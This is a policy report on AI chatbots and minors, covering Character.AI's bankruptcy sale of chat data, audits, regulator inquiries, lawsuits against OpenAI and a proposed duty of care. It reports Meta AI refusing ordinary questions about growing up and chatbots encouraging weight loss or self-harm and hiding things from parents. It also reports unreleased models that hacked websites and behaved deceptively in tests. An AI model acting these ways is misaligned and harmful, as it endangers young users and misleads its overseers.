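Nearly a year later, the company still had about 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million minors, according to its legal filings cited in KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*. Some of these minors were presumably using the features still open to them. The figure doesn't show how many had regained access to open-ended chat.

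Character.AI's parent company withdrew its riskiest product from minors too late to avoid the cost of earlier harm, and it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, the difficulty of making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

### The dispute over the chats

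The bankruptcy meant the company could sell users' conversations. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the data included chat logs, location information and risk scores. State attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). That may be correct under contract law, but few 14-year-olds who confided in a character can have read the policy as permission to sell what they wrote. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions on user data that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested.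 Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at EPIC, compared bankruptcy to a "get out of all your privacy obligations" card, as quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*.

The states also objected to the sale of models trained on sensitive chats, because deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a model learned from it. Jones describes two earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, ordered companies to destroy models along with the data used to train them. One involved Kurbo, a program that had collected personal information from children under 13. Destroying Character.AI's models could make the app almost worthless to a buyer, which is probably why the question was so contentious.

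The auction ended in early December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company created that November with backing from the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the app, the brand and the models. Its bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

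Adults' chats will move to the new owner with their accounts. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises not to transfer the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete it around December 31.

The promise about minors is a real concession, but it leaves gaps. It can't protect minors whom the company believes to be adults. The announcement also doesn't mention people who wrote to a character at 15 and have since turned 18. If the 2.1 million minors are spread evenly from 13 to 17, about 420,000 of them reach 18 each year. The sale also includes the models, along with anything they learned from minors.

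### What a withdrawal plan should say

A company should write its withdrawal plan before launch, while it still has money and nobody is bidding for the data.

The plan should first deal with users who depend on the feature. In the earlier hypothetical example, 400,000 minors use the feature for more than three hours without stopping, and losing it overnight could be painful for them. A few weeks of shrinking time limits, like Character.AI's, would let them prepare. But each extra week also exposes them to the danger that led to the withdrawal, so a gradual ending makes sense mainly when that danger is dependence. In an emergency, such as a character encouraging self-harm, the company should switch the feature off and offer support the same day.

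In both cases the notice should come from the company and explain that the company made the decision. A lonely 13-year-old might otherwise believe that the character had chosen to leave. The characters should not say long goodbyes or ask users to stay. The plan should name a helpline for each country and have trained staff ready for users whose recent conversations suggest a crisis.

The plan should set a deletion date for stored conversations that applies even if the company is sold or goes bankrupt. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that under the initial offer, promises about users' privacy would have ended when the sale closed. Such promises don't help users who are worried about the buyer. The company should delete minors' chats by default, offer each user a copy first, and move adults' chats only if they agree.

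Deleting everything immediately would be a mistake. Families may need the chats to find out what happened, as those in Tumbler Ridge do, and regulators may have ordered the company to keep them. An independent custodian could keep the relevant records sealed until the cases end. The company also needs a record of which conversations trained which model. Without one, it can't remove a child's data from later versions or show a court that it never used that data.

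### Choosing between a fix, a rollback and withdrawal

| | Narrow fix | Rollback | Full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours | Hours to a day, if the old version is ready | Minutes in an emergency, weeks if gradual |
| Side effects | Few, though filters also block harmless requests | Improvements disappear and old faults return | Everyone loses the feature, including those who depend on it |
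| Ease of evasion | Often easy, through new wording, another app or a second account | Hard, if the update caused the fault | Hard within the product, but users can go elsewhere or lie about their age |
| Example | X's limits on Grok | OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o | Character.AI's end of open-ended chat for minors |

Suppose the invented feature sends minors 50 harmful replies an hour, all caused by a faulty update. A proper repair takes ten days. A narrow fix takes two hours and blocks 60% of those replies. A rollback takes 24 hours and stops them all, while switching the feature off takes ten minutes.

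| Response | Harmful replies in ten days |
|---|---|
| Narrow fix only | 4,860 |
| Rollback only | 1,200 |
| Narrow fix, then rollback | 540 |
| Off switch | 8 |

A narrow fix is a good first response to an incident, but it is not enough on its own. OpenAI made a narrow fix to GPT-4o, then rolled back the update. Meta's pause of its AI characters for teens was slower, but it allowed a complete redesign.

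The table covers only harmful replies. It leaves out what users lose when a feature is withdrawn, such as a student's tutor before an exam or a teenager's nightly conversation, so switching a feature off isn't always the best choice. The decision was much easier for Grok, because if X had switched off the editing of photographs of people on January 2, some users would have lost a new and harmless form of entertainment for a few weeks.

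## Checks by regulators, auditors, researchers and courts

A parent who reads that a chatbot directs troubled teens to expert help can't tell whether it does so every time or half the time. Outside groups can check, but each has access to different evidence. Auditors and regulators can obtain internal records as far as an agreement or the law allows. Researchers with test accounts can see what a chatbot writes, but not how often real teenagers get the same reply. Courts can force a company to hand over its internal messages, usually years after the harm.

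### The auditor in the Meta settlement

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved Meta's main settlement with the states on August 26, 2026, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). The settlement's independent auditor will have more access than any outside tester of Meta's apps has had. According to JURIST, the auditor has the right to see relevant data, systems and records and to question staff. The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, which has six members according to Swift (2026). The auditor and the committee will together decide whether Meta is keeping its promises. The auditor can also take concerns to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

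Meta will not choose the auditor. Live Science's opinion article *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough* says this will be the first time someone not chosen by Meta examines the design of its products. The auditor will report every year, and the public will get a summary of each report. No appointment appears to have been announced by early December.

Access to a company's internal records makes it easier to check whether the company keeps its promises. Under one of its promises, Meta must respond within six hours to 90% of teens' reports of harmful content. Suppose it manages only 85%. If an advocacy group sends 20 reports from test accounts, there is a 40% chance that at least 18 get a response in time and Meta appears to comply. If the auditor draws 400 real reports at random from Meta's records, the chance of that mistake is below 1%. The auditor can also check whether the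 slowest responses were to the most serious reports, which the group can't learn from 20 invented ones.

The result still depends on what counts as a response. If an automatic thank-you message counts, Meta could reach 100% without anyone reading a report. The Live Science article criticizes the settlement for relying on Meta's own definitions of critical terms and not requiring detailed public disclosure. The auditor's summaries should therefore give the definition next to each percentage.

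The auditor also can't see privileged material, which is mostly confidential communication with lawyers. Companies have good reasons to want private legal advice, but a company could copy a lawyer into every discussion of a child safety problem. The auditor could discourage this by publishing how many documents Meta withheld as privileged.

If the auditor finds a violation, only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the agreement. A parent who finds that the night block doesn't work on a child's phone can complain to their attorney general but can't sue Meta for breaking the settlement. Individuals and school districts keep their separate claims. New Mexico's court order has no auditor, so the state will have to find violations itself.

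The settlement gives the auditor little to check about generative AI. The age checks matter indirectly, since Meta uses its age estimates to decide who gets its AI protections for teens. The settlement also bars Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. This could be the most useful term for AI if it covers claims about the chatbots in Instagram and Facebook, but a court might have to decide whether it does.

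### Audits in Europe and under the White House accord

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it other services in the previous 12 months and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. If the audit finds a problem, the company has a month to explain in writing how it will respond. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

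These audits can cover a chatbot that belongs to a designated service. They check whether the company met its legal duties, such as assessing the risks to minors, so a company could pass even if its chatbot often gives teenagers bad advice. They are also slow. ChatGPT's duties as a very large search engine begin at about the end of 2026. If its first audit takes a year and OpenAI takes the full three months to publish the report, the public won't see it until early 2028, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

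The newest audits come from a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed at the White House in September 2026. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore hire its auditor before the standards the auditor is supposed to apply are settled.

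| | Meta settlement | EU Digital Services Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Someone other than Meta | The company, under independence rules | The company |
| What the auditor checks | The promises in the settlement | Legal duties, including risk assessment | Model safety |
| Legal force | Binding; courts enforce it | Binding; the Commission can fine | Voluntary |
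| AI features for minors | Barely covered | Covered if they are part of a designated service | No specific terms known |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's three main parts as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Financial auditing has a similar structure, but it works partly because the law sets the accounting rules and punishes false accounts. The accord does not yet have legally set rules or penalties for false reports, although the White House is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord was prompted by concern about the most advanced models, so an auditor could probably meet its terms without testing a teen account. Snap and Character.AI, whose chatbots have been popular with teenagers, did not sign.

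### What regulators have asked

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on September 10, 2025. It sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Truță (2025), in *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*, reports that the agency wanted to know how the companies test for harm, restrict use by minors and inform parents about risks. The FTC also asked for sample outputs, statistics on minors and the safeguards for each age group. The companies had 45 days to answer, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

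The FTC sent these orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law. The agency can ask competitors the same questions and compare their answers, but it has no deadline for publishing its findings. In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Miller and Swift that the study could give lawmakers evidence in a debate that relies on anecdotes and prominent incidents (*US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, 2026). Almost 15 months after the orders, the FTC does not appear to have published the report, and states have passed chatbot laws without waiting for it.

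A second FTC investigation is more adversarial. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported it on September 30, 2026. Two weeks later, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that can lead to a lawsuit. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify. The investigation may reveal little about minors, because its main trigger was a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. But investigators can use the marketing materials they requested to compare what a company told parents with what its staff knew.

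Australia's regulator, eSafety, started with smaller companies. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to the makers of four companion apps, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protect children from sexual conversations and from encouragement of suicide and self-harm. A company that doesn't answer risks penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. In 2023 eSafety fined X A$610,500 for failing to properly answer a similar notice about child abuse material.

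A notice like this gets a company to commit itself in writing, but the regulator still has to rely on the company's description of its own safeguards. The tests of Instagram's teen tools showed that a company can list a safeguard that doesn't work. Regulators would learn more if they asked about each safeguard and then tried it from a test account in the same week.

### Common Sense Media's test of Meta AI

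Advocacy groups can test a live product without anyone's permission. Common Sense Media (2025) published an assessment of Meta AI on August 28, 2025, two weeks after Reuters revealed Meta's content standards. Its testers used accounts registered to teens on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the separate Meta AI app. They talked to both the assistant and AI characters, following the group's standard plan for sensitive subjects.

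The full assessment, Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, describes many failures. When a tester disclosed active self-harm, Meta AI offered no crisis resources. After a tester claimed to weigh 81 pounds, a character gave more weight-loss advice. Meta AI said yes when another tester asked whether to eat a flower that looked delicious. Characters said they were real, and one told a tester it had seen her "in the hallway". Meta AI also refused to answer ordinary questions about friendship and growing up. The testers found its filters for sexual content much better than before but still unreliable.

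The finding about memory is the most useful for engineers because it identifies a specific fault. One tester mentioned that she loved her sister and liked history class. Meta AI saved neither detail, but it saved that she was losing weight and wanted to lose more, and it brought these up in later chats. A company could fix this by excluding weight goals from what its chatbot remembers about a minor, while keeping a separate warning for its safety systems.

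Meta told The Washington Post that it doesn't permit content that encourages suicide or eating disorders and that it was working on the problems. Meta has little basis for objecting to invented teen accounts, since its own contractors were using them to test rival chatbots that same month, as Ticong reported.

The assessment's main weakness is that it gives neither the number of conversations nor the failure rate. Its examples prove that the failures happened, but "regularly" could mean one time in two or one in 20. Meta's red team had found high failure rates in an unreleased product that June, which makes the assessment more believable but doesn't supply the missing rate.

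Without that figure, nobody can measure whether Meta AI has improved. Suppose 20% of the 2025 conversations had failed and Meta has since halved the rate. Testers would need about 200 comparable conversations in each round for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Common Sense Media does not appear to have published a full retest, and it still tells parents in its assessment that there are no parental controls. That was a fair criticism in August 2025, but Meta has since paused teens' access to AI characters and begun showing parents the topics of their teens' chats.

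The overall rating is also too broad to be useful for comparing products. Common Sense Media called Meta AI an "unacceptable" risk in 2025 and gave ChatGPT's teen version the same label in October 2026. A parent choosing between them would learn more from the two failure rates.

### What invented teen accounts can't show

Testers choose what to write, so their results don't measure how often real teenagers write anything similar, which only the company knows. Suppose outsiders find that an AI character fails in 30% of conversations where a teen describes an extreme diet. On the invented feature with 60 million conversations a day, that would mean 1,800 failures a day if one conversation in 10,000 is of this kind, and 180 if one in 100,000 is. A company that calls an outside test unrealistic could resolve the dispute by publishing how often such conversations happen.

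Tests on new accounts can understate or overstate a chatbot's risks. New accounts lack the months of stored notes and shared history that may make a chatbot riskier, but they may also lack the history that a company's safeguards use. Testers who register as teens always get the teen version, so their results don't cover minors who registered as adults. Test accounts also can't show whether a chatbot makes people lonely or leads them to stop seeing friends. To study that, researchers need volunteers, parental consent and months of follow-up.

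Researchers in Europe may be able to get better evidence, because Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large services to study systemic risks. They could ask how often minors' conversations concern self-harm and how conversation length affects the failure rate, without reading anyone's messages. American researchers have no general right to such data, so they will probably keep relying on test accounts, leaks and evidence from trials.

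### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts, and Texas followed later that month. The eight states rely on consumer protection laws and also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). New Mexico used both kinds of claim against Meta and won.

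No court appears to have ruled yet on the eight states' allegations against OpenAI. The states say OpenAI won users' trust by designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teens to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or authorities. Arkansas and Montana accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting minors' data. All eight states say the company misled the public about its safety testing.

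The states want penalties, damages, deletion of data and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can make them safe, a demand that has little to do with children. Putting both subjects in one lawsuit may attract attention, but it could also delay the claims about minors while the parties argue over advanced AI.

OpenAI replies that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has protections for different ages that many other AI products lack. The comparison may well be true, but it wouldn't answer a claim of deception, which depends on whether OpenAI's public statements were accurate.

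The timing of the alleged events will matter more. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its teen version. The states answer that the new version may be no safer, and they have some support from the October tests, in which many parent alerts never arrived. Later improvements could affect what a court orders OpenAI to change, but they don't show that its earlier statements were true.

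Lawsuits can reveal internal company documents that outside testers can't see. Outsiders know about Meta's red-team results and its staff's objections to romantic characters because New Mexico obtained the documents. But New Mexico's case took more than two years to reach a verdict. At that pace, juries would hear the October cases around the start of 2029, and a settlement before then could leave the allegations undecided.

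Consumer protection cases may also discourage companies from making specific safety promises. A promise to send an alert within an hour, for example, is easier to disprove in court than "we take safety seriously", so a cautious lawyer may prefer the vaguer statement. Laws that require companies to publish particular figures would reduce this problem.

### Whether the law should impose a duty of care

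A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Courts can already apply ordinary negligence law to chatbots, but no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) that Congress should require companies to take precautions in designing and running chatbots, to test them for risks to minors, and to publish the results.

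The group mainly argues that companies can abandon voluntary promises when they become inconvenient. According to an analysis it cites, large AI companies had kept only about half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Companies also benefit when children use their products more. Leaked documents described Meta training chatbots to message users first, to "improve re-engagement and user retention". A legal duty would also cover the companion apps that have fewer safeguards and that teenagers can switch to.

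The group also suggests that a duty of care would probably have led OpenAI to catch the missing crisis referrals in its teen version before launch. This is less convincing, because OpenAI already tests its models and a legal duty doesn't improve a poor test. A duty would, however, give the company a stronger reason to look for the failures that outsiders later found.

The main objection is that nobody knows in advance what "reasonable" means. American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, in which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent:

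B < P × L

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a classifier for the invented feature costs $20 million a year and prevents 300,000 harmful replies. If one such reply in 10,000 leads to an injury that a court values at $5 million, the classifier prevents 30 injuries worth $150 million, and leaving it out is careless. If only one reply in 100,000 does, the classifier prevents three injuries worth $15 million, and the company can defend leaving it out. No one has measured that probability for any chatbot. This uncertainty makes a general duty hard to follow, but it is also a good reason to make companies collect the evidence.

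A company that fears lawsuits may also make its chatbot refuse too much. Common Sense Media counted Meta AI's refusals of ordinary questions as a failure, and a law that penalized only harmful replies would encourage more such refusals. To counter this, lawmakers could require companies to report both harmful replies and refusals of ordinary questions. If judges accept OpenAI's argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases that conversations with AI deserve free speech protection, that could limit such a law.

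Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is costly to follow and still doesn't protect children. A single federal duty would reduce the patchwork if it replaced state laws, but replacing them could weaken the stricter rules in California and New York. Ambrose would rely more on transparency and industry standards.

These positions are more similar than they seem, because both depend on companies disclosing how their products perform. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature by its commission on technology and science, recommends mandatory transparency to support independent oversight, rules about design instead of content, and a review of each law's effects after it passes. The most workable approach is probably a duty of care with a short list of required tests and published figures. A company would have some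 protection in court if it met these requirements and would struggle to claim it had been careful if it ignored them. The Meta settlement can't serve as that standard nationwide because it expressly sets no standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions.

### What to ask a company for

A journalist, school or regulator can use the list of requests below for any generative AI feature open to minors. The requests are realistic because the FTC ordered seven companies to provide much of the same material.

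| Ask for | What a missing item suggests |
|---|---|
| Number of minors by age band, including an estimate of those registered as adults | The company relies on stated birthdays |
| The risk assessment, with the date of every version | The company wrote it after launch or hasn't updated it |
| The full rules for minors, with the examples given to staff | The internal rules may be looser than the published ones |
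| Failure rate for each harm, with the number and length of test conversations | The tests were few, short or unfavorable |
| Both error rates of the age check, and the threshold | The company reports only the flattering rate |
| The name of the person who approved the launch, and any objections overruled | Nobody clearly had the power to stop it |
| Crisis alerts flagged, confirmed and delivered, with delivery times by country | The company doesn't check whether alerts arrive |
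| Share of minors with a linked parent | Few families use the controls |
| Share of user reports answered, and how fast | Nobody reads many of them |
| Incidents, with dates of detection and containment | The company finds out about harm from the press |
| A list of safeguards removed or weakened since launch | Removals don't go through review |
| The auditor's instructions and findings | The audit may not have covered the AI feature |

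A missing item is a reason to ask again, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing. A company may withhold a classifier's exact threshold to keep people from evading it, and a small start-up may not have the staff to produce every figure. A large platform has less excuse for publishing its number of weekly users but not how many are minors.

It also helps to compare the figures with one another. Suppose the invented company reports 60,000 conversations about self-harm a day and a failure rate of 0.1%. Minors would then receive about 21,900 harmful replies a year. If the company's incident log lists only 100, either it has noticed one in 219 or its tests don't measure what happens in real conversations. In both cases, the next question should be how the company looks for harmful replies it hasn't logged.
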